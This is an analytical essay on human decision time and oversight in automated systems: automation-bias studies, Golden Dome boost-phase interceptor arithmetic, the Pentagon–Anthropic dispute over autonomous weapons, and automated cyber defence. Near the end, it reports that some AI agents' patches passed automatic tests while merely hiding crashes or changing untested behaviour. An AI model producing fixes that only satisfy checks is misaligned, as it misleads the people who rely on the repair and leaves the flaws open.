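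The crew can gain time for each decision by adding people or reducing the number of decisions. Two operators who share the 20 tracks have six seconds for each, provided they don't duplicate each other's work. If the software can show that 14 are rockets heading for open ground, a single operator has ten seconds for each of the other six. The case for decision support is therefore strongest when a computer can safely discard most of the tracks, as Iron Dome's does with rockets. It is weaker against a swarm of drones or a salvo of missiles that are all heading for something valuable.

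### Whether people check the advice

Even operators who have enough time may not check the computer's recommendations. Automation bias can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Some people make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a task close to air defence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to say whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person had either 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively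 tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People who got every practice round right changed their answers less often than those who got none right. These figures measure reliance rather than error, because the advice was sometimes correct. They also do not isolate the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible.

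In the later study, Kahn and colleagues analysed responses to good and bad advice separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent, after adjustment for factors such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

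The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and counts this as algorithm aversion. The figure is doubtful because, if the advice was correct in about half the rounds, people would have had to reject roughly nine-tenths of it. The number of rounds suggests that the researchers also counted people whose first answer already matched the advice and who therefore had nothing to change.

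Kahn and colleagues also question the reports from Gaza that Hill and Gerras rely on. They think early accounts that Lavender's users had only seconds for each target were probably wrong, and attribute the results to the confidence level Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the case is better evidence about rules set in advance than about hurried operators.

Better software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a thousand correct recommendations has little reason to examine the next one closely. The long quiet periods that dulled the Patriot crews' attention would add to the problem.

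### What time pressure changes

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, warned designers in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that decision support tools could blur who is accountable for a decision. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by a team that included Boussemart, Donmez and Cummings, describes a later military planning experiment in which 16 people had five minutes to match cruise missiles to missions. They could work by hand or ask the computer for a plan that was valid but usually not the best. In the pressured version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to start again.

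Time pressure doubled the odds that people would use the computer, but their performance did not change significantly. The automation may have made up for the lost time, or the pressure may have been too mild to hurt performance. With only 16 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The best result under pressure came from someone who accepted the computer's plan and then changed one pair of missiles. Others said afterwards that they should have used the computer but had been too stressed to think of it.

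*Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) summarises another experiment, in which the computer ranked possible engagements for the operator. When the automation was reliable, operators decided significantly faster but not significantly more accurately. This supports the claim that software saves time, but it does not show that people use that time to decide better.

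More recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with AI advice. They had limited time for half the images. The advice improved their performance overall, but about 7 per cent of the time, an expert gave up a correct estimate because of a wrong suggestion. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger and made the experts rely significantly more on the AI. In earlier studies, time pressure sometimes increased reliance on automation and sometimes reduced it, so its effect probably depends on the task.

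The timing of the advice may matter as much as the time limit. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, showed 17 people a virtual landscape from a drone and asked them to identify targets during the 2.5 seconds that a marker was on the screen. One AI assistant advised them immediately and another after a delay. When the advice was correct, people were right 87 per cent of the time with the fast assistant and 90 per cent with the slow one. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 50 and 61 per cent respectively. The researchers think the delay let people form their own view first. But the slower assistant was also more accurate, and people may have treated its advice differently for that reason.

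The team also simulated groups by combining individual answers. With wrong advice from the fast assistant, groups of eight reached 74 per cent accuracy because many members made the same mistakes, compared with 100 per cent with the slow assistant. A second operator is therefore much less useful as a check if both operators have already seen the same recommendation.

Advice can also discourage people from admitting that they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial incentive to be accurate. Higher stakes made them more willing to withhold judgement and to override the AI, but they were still less willing to withhold judgement than people who had no advice. In air defence, "I don't know" is often the most useful thing an operator can say, because it can lead the crew to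 hold fire and ask someone else.

### When approval adds judgement

A person's approval improves a decision only if that person corrects more harm than they cause. Kaza and colleagues give a way to calculate this. In their experiment, missing a hostile object costs 12 points and mislabelling a harmless one costs 8. Let *p* be the computer's estimate of the chance that an object is hostile. If the computer decides alone, it chooses the cheaper risk:

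computer's expected cost = the smaller of 12*p* and 8(1 − *p*)

If a person decides, the cost depends on how often that person makes each kind of mistake:

person's expected cost = 12*p* × (chance of missing a hostile object) + 8(1 − *p*) × (chance of mislabelling a harmless one)

The table compares the computer with a person who has time to follow the rules correctly and with a person so rushed that they guess.

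| Computer's estimate that the object is hostile | Computer decides | Person with enough time decides | Person guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24 | 0.39 | 4.04 |
| 40% | 4.80 | 0.84 | 4.80 |
| 98% | 0.16 | 1.54 | 5.96 |

A person with enough time to decide greatly reduces the expected harm from errors when the computer's recommendation is uncertain, but slightly increases it when the recommendation is nearly certain. Guessing never improves on the computer's recommendation, even for the most doubtful object. If operators approve every track in a large attack, the easy ones leave them less time for the hard ones.

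Kaza and colleagues tested this with 14 people. For each batch of 30 objects, the software referred either the ones where a person would help most or seven chosen regardless of how doubtful they were. The first method produced significantly lower penalty scores. In separate computer simulations, it reduced them by at least 15 per cent.

Referring only doubtful tracks to a person works only if the computer's estimates are sound. In 2003 Patriot classified a descending Tornado jet as a missile, and such a system might never have referred it to a person. The people in the experiment also followed a more detailed set of rules than the computer did. An operator who sees only the recommendation and the data behind it can contribute less than one who can call headquarters or look through a camera.

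On some tasks, people do better by not intervening. Kahn points out that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely. The pilot still watches the launch closely and remains responsible for the aircraft. Similarly, once an air defence crew has checked that the airspace is clear, it may do better to let the system intercept incoming rockets without approving each one.

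Firing at an aircraft also involves questions that a threat score cannot settle. The ICRC, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, says that commanders may consider a computer's output but must decide for themselves whether a person or object is a lawful target. The time taken for approval is most useful when it is still unclear whether the target is lawful.

### Which remedies have measured support

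Training has some of the best support, though the evidence is indirect. The cadets followed less bad advice than other people their age, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Neither study randomly assigned people to training, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of emergency medicine, cites research in which stressed clinicians still carried out well-rehearsed checklists but communicated less well and performed worse overall. Drills may therefore help a crew launch quickly without helping it notice that the target is unusual. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards to make sure users understand a system's limits, which would more directly help crews with unusual targets.

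*From 911 to Hospital* cites studies in which people relied more on AI advice when they had little time to look at the case first, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time afterwards. An air defence crew could apply this by looking at a track before the recommendation appears, but only if there is time.

In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik proposes a law requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would exempt defences against incoming munitions, and commanders could waive it. Viteznik bases the proposal mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars, who need about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness and keep improving until about seven. Kaza and colleagues' participants needed longer than that for a single radar track. Viteznik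 also says the Patriot operator who shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry put the time at about a minute. The case suggests that even a much longer delay may not help a crew that lacks the right information.

Grouping decisions has weaker support. Approving ten interceptions at once saves time, but Hill and Gerras argue that it leaves the person less aware of what they have approved. Grouping is safest when the tracks are alike, such as rockets from the same launch site, and riskiest when one might be an aircraft. The experiment by Kaza and colleagues supports a different solution, in which the computer handles the clear cases and a person judges the doubtful ones separately.

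The evidence for showing uncertainty is mixed. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, but in only 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The comparison group hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Both described the adviser in general, whereas the Pentagon wants a separate score for each alert. Longer explanations may do harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that they made people rely more on wrong predictions without improving the overall accuracy of their decisions.

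Designers can also make bad advice easier to reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If an operator can approve a shot with one button but needs several steps to refuse it, the design favours approval, especially in the last few seconds. A confidence score would do little to offset that unless it was reliable. About nine in ten of the tracks scored at 90 per cent should be hostile, and the Pentagon could check this on recorded data before it lets operators or automated weapons act on the scores.

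## Golden Dome and the claim of a 90-second response

Golden Dome is a planned American shield against missiles of almost every kind. President Trump ordered it in January 2025 to defend the country against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*. The existing homeland defence is meant only for an attack from North Korea or Iran. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a narrower purpose for the shield, which is to defend against rogue attacks and decapitation attacks, those that aim to kill a country's leaders before they can respond.

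The most novel part of the shield would be in orbit. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) points out that Trump's order requires "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept". These are small rockets on satellites, which would leave orbit and ram a missile while its engines were still burning. The advantage of hitting a missile this early, according to the physics organisation AIP, is that it has not yet released decoy warheads.

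The US Space Force has awarded 12 companies $3.2 billion to develop prototypes. According to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, flight tests should begin in 2027, and a test in 2029 should show whether an interceptor can destroy a missile in flight. Cost estimates for the whole shield range from $175 billion to $3.6 trillion, according to Space.com's *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome*. Unlike ship guns and Patriot, Golden Dome has no combat record, so evidence on its decision time has to come from calculation.

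### Michael's argument

Emil Michael described his 90-second scenario in at least two interviews in March 2026, but news reports left out part of what he said. His fuller wording, in the transcript of All-In's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), was that a Chinese hypersonic missile would leave 90 seconds "before it separates". His argument has three steps:

1. Once the missile separates and releases decoys, the defender no longer knows which object carries the payload, so it is better to hit the missile earlier.
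2. A person cannot react in 90 seconds, and may be unable to tell by eye what they are aiming at.
3. Firing automatically carries little risk, because the shot takes place in space and the target is attacking the United States.

Michael also told Pirate Wires (2026) that it would be impractical to station people in space to find and shoot the missile in time. This adds little, because an operator could approve the shot from the ground. Even through a relay satellite 36,000 km up, a radio signal takes only about a quarter of a second to go up and back down.

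Michael said on the podcast that the right amount of autonomy depends on the risk, and that he would accept less risk in a densely populated area than when firing a laser at a drone. His case for Golden Dome therefore depends on the third step as much as on the 90 seconds.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Michael was explaining why the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's contract did not allow the military to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. During months of negotiation over new terms, Michael presented the company with several scenarios, including a missile attack on the United States.

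The two sides disagree about what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in reply. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dates the exchange to early December 2025. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei wanted the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the first account "patently false" and said every draft of the contract would have allowed Claude to support missile defence.

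In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a defence official gave a similar account of Amodei's answer, but said the scenario involved an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and the meeting was in January.

Michael's accounts differ on whether Anthropic had agreed to an exception for missile defence. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had said missile defence was "maybe" an exception, but that the Pentagon should call each time it needed one. On the podcast, he said Anthropic had granted the exception for hypersonic missiles, and that Amodei's "just call me" referred to any further exceptions. The podcast version is close to Anthropic's. Michael says about 20 people were in the room, but none of them has publicly settled the matter in these reports.

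Both sides therefore seem to have accepted that Claude could help with missile defence, and Albergotti reports that Amodei repeated this to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in February. They still disagreed about what else the Pentagon could use Claude for. Michael said he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years and insisted on terms that allowed all lawful uses.

Anthropic's stated objection was that AI is too unreliable. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), Amodei wrote that today's leading AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and lack the judgement of trained troops. An exception for missile defence is consistent with this if mistakes do less harm there, or if Claude would only help to sort the data. Claude's intended role is unclear from the published accounts.

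In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The Pentagon used two separate legal designations, which Anthropic challenged in different courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

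The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly, Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

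### Which part of the flight lasts 90 seconds

An ICBM takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop a North Korean attack, divides the flight into three phases:

- **Boost:** the engines burn for three to five minutes.
- **Midcourse:** the warhead and any decoys coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes.
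- **Terminal:** the warhead falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute.

Michael's phrase "before it separates" fits only the boost phase, which lasts longer than 90 seconds. The study's main example of a fast-burning missile is North Korea's solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, whose engines burn for about 170 seconds. Sensors would detect it about 30 seconds after launch, and the computer would take another 15 seconds to work out where to send an interceptor.

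The figure is realistic if Michael starts counting when the computer is ready to fire. Ninety seconds from then would be 135 seconds after launch. Frederick Lamb, the physicist who chaired the study, gives similar burn times in his seminar slides, *Golden Dome* (Lamb, 2026). According to the slides, a Hwasong-18 would have to burn for 137 seconds to reach Fairbanks, Alaska, and a Russian Yars missile for 145. If Michael is counting from launch, 90 seconds is too short for any current missile on the slides.

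Neither source gives burn times for Chinese missiles. It is also unclear what Michael means by "hypersonic". Every ICBM travels at more than five times the speed of sound, but people often use the word for a glider that rides up on a rocket and then manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere. The American Physical Society study does not cover gliders.

On either reading, the time available before launching an interceptor is much shorter than 90 seconds, because the interceptor also has to reach the missile. Lamb allows 45 to 75 seconds for that flight, which leaves 15 to 45 seconds. Lamb also allows 30 seconds to establish what kind of rocket it is and whether it is attacking, so a person would have at most 15 seconds to judge the result. Michael is therefore right that people would have very little time in this phase, and they would have even less than his figure.

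If the defenders miss this chance, they have another 20 minutes or more, but the target becomes much harder to identify. An attacker can release dozens of decoys with each warhead, or hide the warhead inside a balloon. A person could not tell these objects apart by eye, and a computer may not be able to either. According to Lamb, the current ground-based system, which attacks missiles in midcourse, has failed about half of 20 tests over 24 years.

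Of Michael's two difficulties, the severe shortage of time therefore comes before the missile releases its decoys, and the confusion comes mainly afterwards. The Space Force wants its orbital interceptors to work in midcourse and against gliders as well as in the boost phase. The 90-second figure does not justify removing the person from a midcourse shot at one or a few missiles.

### What 30 seconds of decision time costs

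An interceptor in orbit soon moves out of range of any particular launch site. The defender therefore needs enough interceptors for one always to be close by, and how close it has to be depends on how far it can fly before the missile's engines stop:

reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − detection time − decision time)

Suppose an interceptor flies at 4 km per second, the missile burns for 170 seconds, and the sensors and computer need 60 seconds to detect and track it. With no decision time, the interceptor has 110 seconds to fly and can reach 440 km. If somebody takes 30 seconds to decide, it can reach only 320 km.

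Each interceptor covers a circle whose area grows with the square of its reach, so the number of interceptors needed varies roughly with 1/reach². Since (440 ÷ 320)² is about 1.9, those 30 seconds nearly double the number needed.

The American Physical Society's study assumes that the computer is ready 45 seconds after a Hwasong-18 launches and that the interceptor must hit by 165 seconds. These inputs give reaches of 480 and 360 km, and the ratio of their squares is about 1.8. But the study estimates a larger increase in the number of interceptors needed to stop one missile, from 1,600 to 3,600, a factor of 2.25.

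The difference arises mainly because an interceptor takes time to reach full speed. At the acceleration the study assumes, ten times that of gravity, it takes about 41 seconds to reach 4 km per second. By then it has covered about 80 km less than the simple formula gives. Subtracting 80 km from both reaches gives 400 and 280 km, and the ratio of their squares is about 2.0. The table compares the Hwasong-18 with the older, liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds.

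| Missile | Decision time | Reach by the corrected formula | Interceptors to stop one missile (study) | Interceptors to stop ten at once (study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 | None | 800 km | 400 | 4,000 |
| Hwasong-15 | 30 s | 680 km | 500 | 5,500 |
| Hwasong-18 | None | 400 km | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Hwasong-18 | 30 s | 280 km | 3,600 | 36,000 |

The formula explains the main pattern, but it is better for comparing cases than for predicting distances, since the study puts the reach against a Hwasong-15 at about 1,000 km. Thirty seconds for a human decision is a small part of the time available against a slow-burning missile, so it raises the number of interceptors needed by between a quarter and two-fifths. It more than doubles the number needed against the Hwasong-18.

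By the corrected formula, taking 10 seconds to decide would raise the number of interceptors needed for one Hwasong-18 from 1,600 to about 2,000, and taking a minute would raise it to about 10,000.

The study puts the initial cost of 400 interceptors at $8 billion to $13 billion. At that price, the 2,000 extra interceptors needed to gain 30 seconds against a single Hwasong-18 would cost $40 billion to $65 billion, or more than $1 billion per second gained. Cheaper rockets and satellites could cut these costs by a factor of ten or more, though the study warns that commercial savings often come with lower reliability.

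El Español's *Estados Unidos desplegará miles de misiles interceptores en el espacio* (2026) reports that the programme will need about 7,800 satellites. By the study's figures, if each carried one interceptor, they could cover four Hwasong-18s launched together if no time were allowed for a decision, but only two if 30 seconds were allowed. Whether a person gets those 30 seconds therefore depends on how many interceptors the United States buys and how large an attack it wants to stop, as well as on the missile's speed.

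All these numbers are low estimates because they assume that every interceptor works, that the attacker uses no countermeasures, and that the system does not have to protect Alaska or some northern cities. Lamb's conference abstract *The "Golden Dome"* (2026) gives slightly higher figures of 4,000 interceptors for one solid-fuelled missile and 40,000 for ten, allowing 30 seconds to assess the situation. Assigning three interceptors to each missile, in case some fail, would triple the total.

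### When automatic fire would also be too late

For some missiles, even an automatic system would have almost no time. Lamb notes that a missile launched from a submarine could hit an American city after burning for 100 seconds. If the computer took 45 seconds to get ready, an interceptor fired at once would have 55 seconds to reach the missile. By the corrected formula, the defender would need about 13,000 interceptors to be sure of having one close enough. Adding a 30-second assessment would leave 25 seconds of flight, and Lamb considers interception in that time impossible in practice.

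An adversary could also respond to Golden Dome by building missiles that burn faster. Lamb cites American designs from the 1980s with burn times of 60 seconds or less. Against one of those, an automatic interceptor would have 15 seconds and travel only about 11 km. Removing the operator would make no practical difference, as with the ship in the first section whose time budget was negative.

Stein and colleagues argue that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures, which would make the shield expensive and brittle. Defense Daily's *Boost-Phase Missile Defense From Space Almost Impossible, Former Trump Officials Say* reports that two former Trump officials, including former under secretary of defense Michael Griffin, questioned whether intercepting missiles from space during their boost phase is physically possible.

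General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, insists that it is possible and that American companies have the technology. The Atlantic Council also thinks technical progress has made a broad shield more achievable than it was in the 1980s. The planned tests may show whether an interceptor can hit a missile in its boost phase. But a successful test against a missile that burns for 170 seconds would not show that the system could stop one that burns for 60 seconds.

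### What the decision time is for

In the American Physical Society study, decision time includes a person's thinking time and any other time after the first estimate of the missile's path that the defence uses to check whether the object is an ICBM, identify its type and course more precisely, or make sure that the defence itself is working properly. A fully automatic system would also benefit from this time. If it fires as soon as it can, it saves the operator's reaction time but acts on less evidence.

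Some of that evidence does not exist at first. A rocket's path shows where it is going only as it turns and picks up speed, and faster computers cannot shorten that wait. An attacker can also launch the missile in one direction and then turn it in another. The study cites earlier work by the National Academies, which found that firing sooner than about 45 seconds after the launch of a solid-fuelled missile would be counterproductive.

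Guetlein sees AI more as decision support than Michael's example suggests. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that he expects it to help people and systems decide faster. The American Physical Society says that better sensors and machine learning might also provide more time, but that nobody has yet measured how much.

On Lamb's timeline, calculating a missile's path and identifying it take 45 seconds after detection. If software could do both in 15 seconds, an operator could take the other 30 to decide and still fire 75 seconds after launch, the firing time behind the study's estimate of 3,600 interceptors. The Pentagon could instead fire 30 seconds earlier and buy fewer than half as many interceptors. Faster software therefore reduces the number of extra interceptors needed to allow time for a human decision, but does not guarantee that the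 Pentagon will allow that time.

### Whether a mistaken shot would be low risk

Michael's third step, that the target is "trying to hit you", assumes that the system has identified it correctly. Lamb lists other things a rising rocket might be, including a shorter-range missile aimed at someone else, a test launch and a rocket carrying a satellite. Shooting down any of these would be an attack on another country's property and could kill any astronauts on board.

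A false detection, in which there is no rocket, would do less direct damage but could still be dangerous. Orbital interceptors can also destroy satellites, so Russian or Chinese commanders who saw a group of them leave orbit might think an attack on their own satellites had begun.

The effects would also reach the ground. To stop a North Korean missile in its boost phase, the United States would often have to hit it over China, hundreds of kilometres inside the border. The American Physical Society expects the defence to fire at least several interceptors, and perhaps dozens, and parts of them to come down in China or Russia. Even a successful hit might leave the warhead intact, and it could then explode in China, Russia, Canada or a different part of the United States. These risks may be worth taking to save a city, but a test launch would not threaten one.

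In peacetime, almost every rocket the system detects will be harmless. If it tracked 300 launches a year and mistook one in 1,000 for an attack, it would fire at a harmless rocket about once every three years. No country has launched an ICBM at the United States, so even a very accurate system would probably make more mistaken shots than correct ones until a nuclear war began. Patriot had the same problem in Iraq, but the consequences with Golden Dome would be far more serious.

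A person with 30 seconds might prevent some of these mistakes, especially if they already knew which launches other countries had announced for that day. They could also ask whether an attack made sense in the political situation. But 30 seconds would do little to help an operator who had little more than the computer's classification to go on, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

The United States could require human approval in peacetime and switch to automatic fire in a crisis. That would reduce mistaken shots, but it would leave the system slower against a surprise attack, including the decapitation strike that Golden Dome is supposed to stop. It would also allow automatic fire when a mistake was most likely to start a war. Lamb warns that cutting decisions to tens of seconds would require a lot of automation and make accidental escalation to nuclear war more likely. Lamb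 opposes the whole programme, but this danger does not depend on whether the interceptors work well, because one that missed a Chinese test missile could still cause a crisis.

The strongest reason to fire automatically is the harm a real attack would do. The American Physical Society estimates that one nuclear warhead could kill a million people in a large city. But unlike a ship's gun, which is the crew's last chance to stop a missile, an orbital interceptor would be the first of several chances. If operators hold fire because they are unsure, ground-based interceptors can still try to hit the warhead during the next 20 minutes, although decoys and the interceptors' poor test record make that second chance much less reliable.

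The number of launches also matters. A single rocket could easily be a test or a satellite launch, but an innocent explanation would be much less likely for ten rising together towards the United States. The Pentagon could require a person's approval to fire at a single rocket and allow automatic fire against a large salvo, when there are more targets to judge and less doubt about what is happening. It would still have to make sure that the ten tracks came from independent sensors, because one fault can produce several false missiles at once.

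## Automatic responses to cyberattacks

Organisations let machines act alone more readily in cyber defence than elsewhere, largely because mistakes are easier to reverse. If security software wrongly blocks an employee's account, an administrator can restore it in a minute, but nobody could restore a harmless rocket that Golden Dome had destroyed. The Cipher Brief's contributor also treats cyber defence as the easier case, because a failure there means a compromised network rather than a destroyed building.

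Some attacks also spread too fast for anyone to respond by hand. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between computers, infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike testified in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025) that human intruders are slower but getting faster. CrowdStrike has an interest in that claim because it sells its products partly on their speed.

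Another measure is how soon attackers exploit a newly published flaw. According to The Cipher Brief, the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by a coalition of security researchers, shows the average time falling below a year in about 2021, a month in 2025 and a day in 2026. The tracker projected that it would fall below an hour by the end of 2026. The tracker comes from an industry that benefits from alarm about speed, but even its average of less than a day gives defenders hours to repair a flaw, whereas they have minutes to contain a worm.

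The number of events is at least as big a problem. Suppose a company's computers record 10 million events a day, of which 100 belong to an attack. A detector that catches all 100 and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest will raise about 10,100 alerts, 99 per cent of them false. At five minutes per alert, the company would need about 105 analysts working eight hours a day. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, call this the base-rate fallacy, where a detector with a tiny error rate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. The company therefore needs automation to handle the volume, but automatically blocking everything the detector flags is risky because most of it is harmless.

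### From detection to recovery

Suppose that at 3 am a program on an employee's laptop starts encrypting thousands of files, as ransomware does. Organisations differ in how they respond, but a typical sequence looks like this:

| Step | What happens | Does it wait for approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software on the laptop notices the unusual activity | No |
| Score | The software estimates how likely it is to be an attack | No |
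| Contain | The software stops the program, cuts the laptop off from the network or blocks the employee's account | Not if the score is high and the machine is an ordinary one; often yes for an important server |
| Alert | An analyst receives the evidence and a record of what the software did | No |
| Recover | The analyst reconnects the laptop, or has it wiped and rebuilt | Yes |

The customer usually chooses how much the software may do on its own. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that its product can observe, detect or prevent malicious activity, depending on the customer's policy. This resembles the choice between Patriot's two firing modes, except that a company can set a different mode for each machine. It can let the software isolate any laptop immediately but require a person's approval before it disconnects the payroll server.

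### The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016

In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest to see whether machines could attack and defend software without people. Seven systems had to find hidden flaws in a set of programs, attack their opponents' copies and patch their own. The 82 programs were much simpler than commercial software and could call on the operating system in only seven ways, according to GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* records that the final ran for 96 rounds over about nine hours, so each round lasted just under six minutes.

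The machines were certainly fast. They found and patched recreations of several famous flaws, including the one Slammer used, in less than five minutes, according to Davidson, in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*. Davidson, whose team came second, also gives the scoring formula for each program in each round:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still worked properly and how much any patch had slowed it down. Security was 2 if no opponent broke in and 1 if one did. Evaluation rewarded successful attacks on opponents. Installing a patch took the program out of service for one round.

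Excluding the bonus for attacks, a working program earned 200 points in a round when nobody broke in and 100 when somebody did. A team that took its program out of service for a round to patch it lost 100 points if opponents were already breaking in and 200 if they were not. If opponents were breaking in every round, a perfect patch made up the loss in the next round and gained 100 points in each round after that. If nobody was attacking, the loss was permanent. A patch that slowed the program might also reduce the score in every later round.

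Most of the machines patched too much. Davidson's slides list each system's "defensive gains", apparently the points it saved on programs that opponents broke into, minus the points it lost by defending programs that nobody broke into. Two of the seven systems had a net gain, and the other five each lost between about 10,000 and 25,000 points. The winner, Mayhem, ranked sixth for security but first for availability. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) explains that Mayhem tested each patch before using it. If a patch slowed the program by more than 5 per cent, it could be better to keep running the flawed original unless somebody seemed to be attacking it.

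Iannacone and Bridges report that one of the competing teams later simulated an entry that did nothing, and calculated that it would have come third. According to the passage quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, the team made the pessimistic assumption that a program was exploited in every round after the first successful attack on any team. But the result depends heavily on the scoring rule, which let a compromised program keep half its points. A bank whose customer database is stolen loses much more than half the value of its defences. So although the simulation is good evidence that hasty repairs can do more damage than many attacks, it gives little reason to avoid such repairs on real networks.

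### AI agents that write patches

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, used large language models and real open-source software. In the final, in August 2025, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The systems also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 12 of them. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *SoK*.

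Zhang and colleagues then gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI agents, and had experts check every patch that passed the automatic tests. The experts found that 38 per cent of the patches by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, were wrong, and 46 per cent of the other agent's. Some of the wrong patches only hid the crash, and one changed the colours at the edges of images, which the tests did not cover. The two highest-scoring systems in the contest got 16 and 21 per cent of their patches wrong.

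Both simpler agents used models from 2025, and newer systems seem to do better. *P2Patch* (2026), published in October, describes an AI system that repaired 98 of 101 flaws to its reviewers' satisfaction. The reviewers rejected only one patch that had passed the automatic checks. On average, however, the patches blocked only about 85 per cent of tests that the system had not seen, so a patch can stop the known attack and satisfy a reviewer but still leave the flaw open to other attacks.

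Human review is therefore imperfect, but it caught many bad patches from the 2025 agents with modest effort. Checking each agent's patches took one person-week, or about 45 minutes per patch for more than 50 patches. The Cipher Brief's contributor argues that sending each AI-written patch to a person can make the defender lose. With an average of several hours before the first attack, there is time for a 45-minute review if enough reviewers are available. If the average drops below an hour, there will often be too little time. Even then, defenders could let the machine restrict access to the flawed program immediately and have a person check the permanent repair.

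The contest also showed a need for people to keep the systems running, separate from reviewing patches. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to whether the systems kept running. Two early leaders lost ground partway through, probably because one very large program filled their disks. Another system's main computer ran out of memory and never recovered. An engineer would have had days to restart it, but the rules did not allow anyone to intervene.

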